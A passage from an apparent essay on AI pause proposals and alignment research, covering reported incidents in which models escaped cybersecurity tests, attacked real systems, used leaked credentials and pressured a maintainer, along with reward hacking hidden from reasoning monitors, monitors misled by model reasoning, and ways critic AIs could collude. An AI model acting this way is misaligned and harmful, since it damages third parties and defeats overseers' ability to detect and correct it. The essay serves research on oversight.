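| **You rush** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 20) / 2 = 35 |

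If the rival rushes, rushing is your better choice, since 35 is better than 20. If the rival holds back, holding back is better, because rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk for a modest political gain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. It is stable for both sides to rush or for both to hold back, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do. With these values, holding back is the better choice if you think there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will do the same. A government that keeps saying its rival is bound to cheat can therefore cause a race it wanted to avoid.

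The result depends on these values. If your country valued a shared order at less than about 56, rushing would be better in both columns and the prisoner's dilemma would return. But if two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one, the payoff when both rush may fall from 35 to below 20, and then holding back is best even against a rival who rushes.

Disbelief in the risk is probably the greater difficulty. Carlsmith admits that leaders who do not believe in the risk will rush regardless of what others do, and would not want an agreement in which everyone slows down. The stag hunt is a reason for governments to seek an agreement only if they already take extinction seriously.

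### The MIRI team's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The agreement limits the computation used in training, which Scher and colleagues count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to forbid training DeepSeek-R1 again, since that Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

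To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a country broke the rules, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and then whatever other means they had to disrupt the work.

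The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues regret it but consider it necessary, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 now, and a fixed limit on training computation would no longer restrict much. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

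The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and also propose smaller steps towards it. Some of their assumptions have quickly become outdated. They wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, but by August 2026 Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

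### Kokotajlo's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's creators, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

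Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, and AI improves at a more ordinary pace.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish their training methods and what happens in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that nobody gains an overwhelming lead.
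- **Keep progress reversible.** If the agreement collapses, the parties destroy the computing capacity they have built since it began.

The blogger hardlyworking1 gives a rough order of events in *Executive summary*, a reader's summary. Countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under the transparency rules. Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI is better than the top human experts. A vast workforce of these systems then helps with alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

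The plan's supporters think verification is affordable because about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments can declare. They estimate that it would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But they see only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt the plan or something like it. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An early step could be to require companies to use 80% of their computing capacity to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

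The MIRI treaty and Plan A therefore differ in timing as well as length. The treaty tries to keep AI below the level at which it could automate research, whereas Plan A lets AI reach that level slowly and then uses it. In the timing example's terms, MIRI wants a very long early pause, while Kokotajlo wants a long pause that comes later.

### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a narrower measure, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. A press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

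The discussion draft contains the provision that could buy the most time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. The centre could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

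The draft grants a power to set limits but contains no specific limits. Limits on the growth of capabilities would also be hard to apply. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, and a company could go to court over such a difference. Regulators can check inputs such as computing capacity much more easily.

The draft is not law and has only one Republican sponsor. It would let the government order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. At twice the earlier pace, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it previously did in three years. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports a blunter plan by Representative Ro Khanna, who wants to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

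### Catching up after a pause

A pause may only postpone progress if companies keep building data centres that they are not allowed to use fully, because all that capacity could come into use at once when the pause ends. Kokotajlo thinks that if an agreement collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing capacity they had before, and AI would then pass through the dangerous stage faster than if nobody had paused.

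His remedy is the principle of reversibility. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or build its own in places where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. This would remove the advantage of breaking the agreement. Each government would have to let its rival threaten some of its most valuable property, which is a lot to ask, but nuclear powers have lived with greater threats.

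The remedy also works only for hardware. Nobody can destroy a better training method once people know it, and Plan A would have companies publish their methods. A decade of published research could make the old chips much more dangerous than they were at the start. The MIRI treaty deals with this by also restricting research, which makes the agreement much more intrusive.

Carlsmith replies differently. He thinks good restraint would work as a series of gates, and that it is misleading to imagine one pause followed by an unchanged race. Developers would have to show that the next stage is safe before they begin it, and the same rules would still apply afterwards, so there would be no single moment when everyone is free to catch up. This is a good answer only if the agreement lasts.

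### Rivals who do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In the timing example, six more months with AI help add 15 units of work, bringing the total to 115, still far short of the 150 needed. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between the United States and China to gain perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up, which would be just enough in the example.

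The six months may be a low estimate. A rival needs that long to reach the point where the leader stopped, and then has to advance without the leader's work to follow. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, even a slowdown in the United States alone would gain more time than the length of the lead.

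Secret projects are a harder case. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing capacity would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips. But inspectors can find a data centre far more easily than a group of researchers working on algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons.

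Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition that controlled chips could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. If the timing example is roughly realistic, a few years may be enough for the research, provided that AI can help with it.

Trust is also a problem. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a neutral regulator, which then decides whether the next system is safe enough to build. The United States and China have no such neutral party. An American developer that showed its methods to an international inspectorate would have to assume that they would reach Beijing. Plan A avoids the problem by having everyone publish. But the commentator Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be drawn to the deal by access to American methods and time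 to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

Neither side has a full reply to this. Governments might accept losing a lead if they became frightened enough, and the stag hunt suggests that fear of extinction could do this. That would take a large change in political opinion, but Carlsmith reasonably points out that such a change may come as AI begins to transform people's lives.

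### Who would control the brakes

Capability restraint requires someone to decide who may build AI, and that power could itself be dangerous. Carlsmith counts this among his main worries about restraint, though national regulation does not worry him much. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could similarly approve or refuse new systems without controlling them.

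The separation is much harder to maintain between countries. A plan might merge all advanced development into one international project, or depend on one country becoming strong enough to enforce the rules on everyone else. The body with the power to slow development would then also control the most powerful AI. But if democracies slow down and authoritarian countries do not, the democracies may lose a lead that matters for a very long time. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

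Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people may end up controlling the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. They concede that governments could abuse powers to track chips and monitor researchers, but think those powers are a smaller threat. Plan A addresses the problem more directly by keeping several companies and countries at a similar level and leaving each country to regulate its own companies.

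This reply is convincing about loosely regulated racing, but it does not show that every form of restraint is safer. The rules that seem least likely to concentrate power are limits on chips and training that have an expiry date and are supervised by several independent bodies. A single world project run by the leading military power is a far riskier way to gain the same time.

### The cost to people now alive

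If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and extend life, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom analysed this tradeoff in 2026, considering only the interests of people who already exist. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom found that they would generally benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most, even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence was as high as 99%. The benefit of waiting depends mainly on how fast the risk falls during the delay. This seems far from Bostrom's 2014 remark that humanity should perhaps wait another generation or two, though he was then considering humanity's whole future.

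About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. For people now alive, another year's delay is therefore roughly worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith believes is too high.

Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. For them, the main cost of delay is that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, might destroy civilisation first. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, so even a small improvement in AI safety would justify waiting.

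Suppose the risk from AI is 20% now, 15% after one year of delay and 14.5% after two. The first year of delay is worthwhile by any of these standards because it removes five percentage points of risk. The second removes only half a point, which is too little to justify the delay for the sake of people now alive, but enough if future generations count heavily. Carlsmith expects the early years of a pause to bring large gains because researchers would do the easiest work first. He supports a delay of at least a few years if people could manage it well.

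The same reasoning is an argument against continuing a pause until someone proves that AI is safe, as some advocates want. If the risk is already low and hardly falling, waiting may do more harm than good. The background risk could also rise during the pause, for instance because existing AI makes biological weapons easier to develop.

A slowdown could still preserve most of AI's benefits. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. The figures are speculative, but a world that keeps and uses the AI it already has would still make considerable progress.

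### When alignment research needs better models

A pause may also delay the safety research it is meant to make time for. If researchers can learn how to align advanced systems only by studying them, a pause merely postpones the danger.

How much a pause limits safety research depends on when it begins. A halt in 2015 would have left researchers with systems from which they could learn little about language models, while a halt in late 2026 would leave them with models that already do research. Under the MIRI treaty, they could still study and use models that exist when it takes effect. Carlsmith's gates would also allow more capable systems once there is good evidence that the next stage is safe, but this means taking some of the risk the pause was supposed to avoid.

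The plans differ mainly on whether these models can safely do much of the alignment work. Scher and colleagues doubt that early general AI will be either aligned or controllable, and call depending on its help an irresponsible gamble. Kokotajlo doubts that humans could finish within a decade without AI help. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, would finish in a few years.

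Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use a pause to make humans more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods, apply them to people and then wait for those people to do the work. A computer emulation of a human brain could think faster, but fewer than 500 people work directly on that technology. Anyone who rejects help from AI therefore needs a very long pause, which is the hardest kind to enforce.

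## Learning from experiments on capable systems

Gaining time only helps if researchers learn something during it. The second benefit Drexler expected from transitional measures was the chance to experiment with working AI systems. He considered research on superintelligent agents "by nature abstract and long-term" and thought it offered little that developers could act on. Experience with working systems might surprise researchers and change the questions they ask as well as the answers. He also hoped these experiments would bring people who study AI risk closer to people who build AI.

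To lower risk, an experiment on a capable system has to teach researchers something new and stay contained, so that it does not cause the kind of harm they are studying. Its lesson also has to hold for stronger systems, and developers have to act on it. Nobody could check these conditions in 2015, but in 2026 developers ran into cases that bear on all of them, mostly by accident.

### Going back and trying again

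The checkpoints and recorded steps on Drexler's tool path let researchers undo mistakes. Researchers can also use them to vary a single step on the way to a strange result and examine the states in between.

One way researchers now learn from experiments on capable systems is to compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Apollo Research and OpenAI used this method to test whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, makes it care about pleasing whatever grades it. They gave each version invented documents about what its grader likes and what some other authority, such as the user or the law, likes, then measured whom the model tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small course project, tried the same on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this training, and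 did not find the effect.

The other way is to replay a transcript. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the text so far is a nearly complete record of its situation. Researchers can cut the text at any point, change a line, and let the model continue from there many times. This takes much less compute than retraining. Anthropic used replays to investigate the incidents it disclosed in summer 2026, but relied mainly on reading what the models had done and written.

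### Google's accidental experiment

Developers look for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning. A common kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. If training penalises a model for reasoning about such a shortcut, the model may stop taking the shortcut or only stop mentioning it. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that pressure on the reasoning could teach a model to trick its grader.

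Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that did not contribute to any product. During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

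If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused them to fall in the other one. This is still one small run with indirect measures. People had predicted the direction of the effect, but Google needed the experiment to estimate its size. The result also mattered to Anthropic, which discovered in spring 2026 that it too had trained on written reasoning by accident in a fraction of its runs.

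*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models to reproduce earlier Anthropic work, provides a better example of a surprise. The researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but they wrote reasoning in which they appeared to solve the problem honestly, even though nobody had set out to punish them for admitting to cheating.

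### Tests that reached real systems

To test whether their models could help with cyberattacks, developers give them a practice target and have them try to retrieve a hidden piece of information from it. In 2026, several models got out of these exercises and into other people's systems.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected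 to the internet, although the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs. Models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, adds that they created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports no known real-world harm.

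Anthropic's incidents caused some harm. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one leaked login details that the model used to enter that company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and copied and altered the company's user records.

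So containment failed in one case because a model broke out, in another because people made a mistake, and in the third because the testers had decided to allow access. The damage was small, and such failures seem to be rare. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But rare failures are tolerable only if the system that gets out can't do much harm. If it were able to cause a catastrophe, one misconfigured test among millions could lead to one.

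### What replaying the transcripts revealed

Anthropic first explained the incident as an honest mistake by the models. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning, so the company concluded in July that the incident was closer to an operational failure. It withdrew that conclusion in its September assessment, after reading the transcripts more closely and running a series of experiments on them.

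The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real in about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

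The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The model now said 88% of the time that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a line stated unambiguously that the system was live, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% if it came three turns earlier.

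Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, but found no sign that it had goals beyond the task. Replays have limits too, since a model that continues from a bad beginning may behave badly partly because of it.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. Unprompted, it almost never checked whether it had permission. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a years-old business made no real difference, since the model had already identified the company as real. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. A firm prohibition in the user's message stopped the behavior completely.

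This is good evidence for Drexler's second benefit. A few weeks of study, much of it experimental, overturned a plausible explanation that the company had already published, and changed the remedy. If the models had only been misinformed, accurate instructions would have been enough, but they also needed different training.

### Whether the lessons hold for newer models

Anthropic built a simulated version of the scenario and ran it 150 times per model, with another AI trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic also replayed the real transcripts from points just before the harmful actions. The newer models backed off more often than the original models, except that Opus 5 did worse on one of the three transcripts.

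Such improvements are hard to interpret if models can tell that they are being tested. A model may attack less because it has better motives or because it knows it is being watched, and only better motives would carry over to real use. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that their surroundings were fake, so noticing the test does not explain their better behaviour there. Anthropic is still cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

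Noticing a test can also make a model behave worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. A model that attacks companies because it correctly judges them to be imaginary may be harmless in real use. Test awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. This makes test results less informative, and developers can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

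Cheating presents a similar difficulty. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. One reason to care, as the title indicates, is that small cheats may predict large ones, but experiments are needed to test this.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately built a flawed model. They trained an Opus-class model in 80 real training environments (tasks paired with the programs that score them) that rewarded cheating or could easily have done so. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, a model trained this way attacked in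 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The model had not behaved as badly before the extra training, so the cheating very probably caused the worse behavior.

The results of the reproduction on open models are less clear. Those models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests. The link from small cheats to serious harm seems real, but it also seems to depend on the model and the training. Because the finding does not reliably carry over between today's models, it is a weak basis for confidence about much stronger ones.

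### Acting on what people learn

Anthropic reports an example from February 2026 that closely fits Drexler's method. While training Mythos Preview, developers noticed that it addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training, returned to a version that had not learned these habits, and changed the training environments before continuing.

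In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repairs. After the July incidents, it paused some tests and training, and built a monitor that stops a model as soon as it tries to leave its test environment. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the UK institute also changed how it runs tests. Anthropic began its original search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so competitors do learn from each other, at least from serious incidents.

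The record on noticing problems early is weaker. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal anything as severe as the July incidents. The additional incident it found in August had happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

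The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes another late discovery. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute infers that developers should release systems in stages and renew permission at each stage. This seems right for systems whose mistakes people can survive.

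### The first critical try

None of the models in these experiments could have taken over the world, but developers may eventually build one that could. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try", because people would not get another if it failed. Earlier experiments may not help, because a system planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would behave well in all of them. Researchers cannot safely test such a system by giving it a real opportunity to take over, because it might succeed.

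Researchers can test a system by giving it a fake opportunity to attack, but the test only works if it fools the system. Suppose a dangerous system attacks whenever it is fooled, and each test has a 10% chance of fooling it. The probability that it passes 50 independent tests is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so 50 passes would be strong evidence of safety. If each test has only a 0.1% chance of fooling it, that probability rises to about 95%, and 50 passes would be almost worthless as evidence. More capable systems will probably be harder to fool.

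One reply is that capability increases gradually, so the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and most of what researchers learned about it should still apply. This helps with faults that grow along with capability. It doesn't help with a system that is waiting for a chance to attack, because a small increase in capability may be enough to make an attack promising. Behaviour already changes unevenly between models. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of severely harmful actions was 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, was in the middle.

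A better reply is to test detection methods on deliberately flawed models. Researchers can train a fairly weak model to behave well until it sees a chance to do harm, then check whether colleagues who have not been told about the flaw can detect it with their methods. This does not require a system that could take over. The remaining problem is that a flaw people put in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

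### Many imperfect checks

In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman builds a strategy from these replies. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model as well as they can and audit it at several stages with many methods. They might look for worrying concepts in its internal activity, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and read its reasoning. If they see a warning sign, they look for a rough cause, rewind the later part of training and try again. Once the warnings stop, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

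Bowman expects this to succeed after a reasonably small number of attempts, and thinks a model that passes the checks will very likely be aligned. He does not expect anyone to have a theory that predicts whether a given attempt will work, and he thinks competition may leave developers too little time to develop one. No single check would be reliable, but he argues that a model of roughly human-expert ability could not evade half a dozen good ones at once.

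He acknowledges that each round of catching a bad model and retraining also selects, slightly, for models that the checks miss. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned model, and the checks catch 95% of those with no false alarms. Then about 2% of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers need about 1.4 attempts on average to get a pass. If 90% of attempts go wrong, 31% of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers need about 7 attempts. Needing many attempts is therefore evidence that the model that finally passes is misaligned. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Developers will do better than this if they find the real cause of a fault, and worse if they only train away its symptoms.

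Warning signs are also often ambiguous, since an error and a bad intention can look the same from outside. Each new attempt may be slow and expensive. The most serious weakness, as the problem of the first critical try would suggest, is that the approach may not work on systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety. Bowman expects it to fail for them, since they might get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by the time systems that capable exist, AI systems of about human level will be doing much of the safety research.

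Bowman wrote before the 2026 incidents, which give his plan mixed support. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the transcripts and found that several would have stopped most of the attacks. But one monitor that reviews a model's work after the fact would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Checks that rely on the same misleading text can therefore fail together, so six of them may offer little more protection than one.

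### Building dangerous systems to study them

Companies that build the most capable models often argue that safety research needs such models. Critics answer that each new model shows rivals what is possible and speeds up the race, leaving less time to apply what researchers learn. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. It supports a verifiable industry-wide slowdown so that safety research can keep up, but it has also kept releasing stronger models.

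The 2026 experiments mostly support the critics on the narrow question of what research needs. Google's result came from a small run outside its products, and several of the other experiments used open models or existing ones. The July incidents involved some of the most capable systems, but nobody had planned them as alignment experiments. By spring, Anthropic was also producing new training environments faster than it could check them, so it already had more material to learn from than it was managing to use.

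The critics' case is weaker when a company would build the model anyway for commercial reasons, because studying it thoroughly then adds little to the race and may prevent an accident. Researchers also can't rely on old models forever, since nobody would have predicted from Opus 4.8 that Mythos 5 would behave so much worse. They need access to new systems occasionally, but not as often as companies now produce them. They would probably learn more from spending longer on each model before training the next than from having a stronger model.

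## Getting reliable answers from systems that are not trusted

The third benefit Drexler hoped for, help from capable AI in managing capable AI, looks circular. People would want the help because nobody knew how to align such systems, so the system they asked might itself be misaligned. If they asked for a training method that makes an AI accept correction, a system with goals of its own could recommend one with a loophole. They might well miss the loophole, since they asked only because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

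Developers could ask a second system to check an untrusted system's answer, but the second might also be misaligned and might protect the first. In Section 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler argued that people can still get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they trust none of them. Some systems propose answers, others look for faults in the proposals, and others judge the results. He allowed that any of them might want to deceive people, but he assumed that the systems are competent and that developers can control what information each one receives.

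Drexler published the argument again in a 2022 online post and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* in 2025, where it supports his agency architectures. In 2025 he identified it as the idea Minsky had urged him to publish.

### What twenty critics are worth

Suppose 20 AI critics examine the training method, and each has only a 20% chance of finding the loophole. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so the group catches the deception about 98.8% of the time.

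Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all the critics share a blind spot that covers this loophole. They can then catch it only in the other 70% of cases, so the chance that they catch it falls from 98.8% to 0.7 × 98.8%, or about 69%.

| Number of critics | Caught, if critics are independent | Caught, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 69% |
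| 50 | 99.999% | 70% |

Adding critics cannot raise the last column above 70%. But halving the chance of a shared blind spot, to 15%, would raise the result for 20 critics to 84%.

The blind spot also makes a lack of objections weaker evidence that a proposal is honest. Suppose 10% of proposals are deceptive, and the critics never object to an honest one. If 20 independent critics find nothing wrong, the chance that the proposal is deceptive falls to about 0.1%. With the blind spot, it falls only to about 3%, which may be far too high for a method of training very powerful systems.

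Critics can all fail to report a loophole for two reasons. They may all find it and deliberately keep quiet, which is collusion, or they may all miss it because they learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. The effect on the odds of catching the loophole is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Separating the critics so that they cannot collude does not correct mistakes they all learned in training.

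The calculation also assumes that people recognise a good objection when they get one. Real critics raise false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of objecting to an honest proposal, 64% of honest proposals will draw at least one objection from a group of 20, so people can't reject every proposal that draws one. Telling good objections from false alarms is manageable when a critic can point to a specific case in which the method fails, because people can try that case. It is much harder when the critic only offers an opinion that the method is unwise.

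### Conditions for and against collusion

Drexler's argument is mainly about deliberate collusion. In 2019 he listed five conditions that make it easier and five opposite conditions that make it harder, and in 2022 he added the pair on communication. A "defector" here is a system that stops colluding and exposes the others.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Reason to choose the disrupting condition anyway |
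|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several proposals give people more to choose from |
| The plan survives some defectors | One defector ruins the plan | Any one critic can catch a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposing and criticising are different jobs |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Parts depend less on one another |
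| Repeated dealings and visible actions | Single decisions, mostly out of sight | A fixed model gives stable results |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system needs only the facts for its task |

The right-hand column matters a lot to Drexler, because safeguards that people want for other reasons are more likely to survive commercial pressure. For example, developers who want reproducible results keep systems from reading a common clock, and this minor habit also makes it harder for the systems to time a coordinated move.

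Drexler also considered the extreme case in which superintelligent systems deduce from almost no information that others like them exist, and decide to cooperate without communicating. He argued that systems this clever would also deduce that other, different systems are acting as judges and competitors, and would conclude that joint deception is too risky.

How much it helps to use more systems depends on how independently they decide. Suppose a deception needs all 20 systems to take part, and each would join with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, all 20 join only 12% of the time. If they reason so similarly that they always make the same choice, all 20 join 90% of the time. So independence is as important for preventing a conspiracy as it is for finding mistakes.

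The argument shows that nothing forces AI systems to collude, but the phrase "readily be avoided" in Drexler's section title is too confident. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, written in 2017 from an early version, finds merit in his ideas but recommends much more uncertainty than his texts suggest. His claim about good engineering has also held up only in part. Developers use several critics, but they also let agents share files, messages and memories because teams work faster that way. The low cost of general models also favours using one for every role.

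### How rivals can reach a deal

Opposed goals do less to prevent collusion than one might expect. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), Paul Christiano gives the example of two AI agents that each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, that agent gets 1 point and the thief loses 2. Each agent seems to have good reason to stop the other, so it looks as if neither will steal.

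But both agents do better if they let each other steal. Suppose that after each day the game continues with probability *p*. An agent that keeps to an unspoken pact expects 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, or 1/(1 − *p*) points. An agent that breaks it gets 2 points today, one for its own cookie and one for stopping the other agent, and then nothing, because each now guards against the other. Keeping the pact is better if 1/(1 − *p*) is more than 2, so *p* must be more than one half. If the agents meet only once, breaking the pact gives 2 points and keeping it gives 1, so the pact fails. This is why Drexler prefers single decisions.

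Christiano pointed out that even a single meeting may not be enough. The agents might be able to read each other's reasoning, use whatever they can observe of each other as a signal, or think so similarly that each can predict the other. Anyone who relies on blocking these routes one by one has to find all of them.

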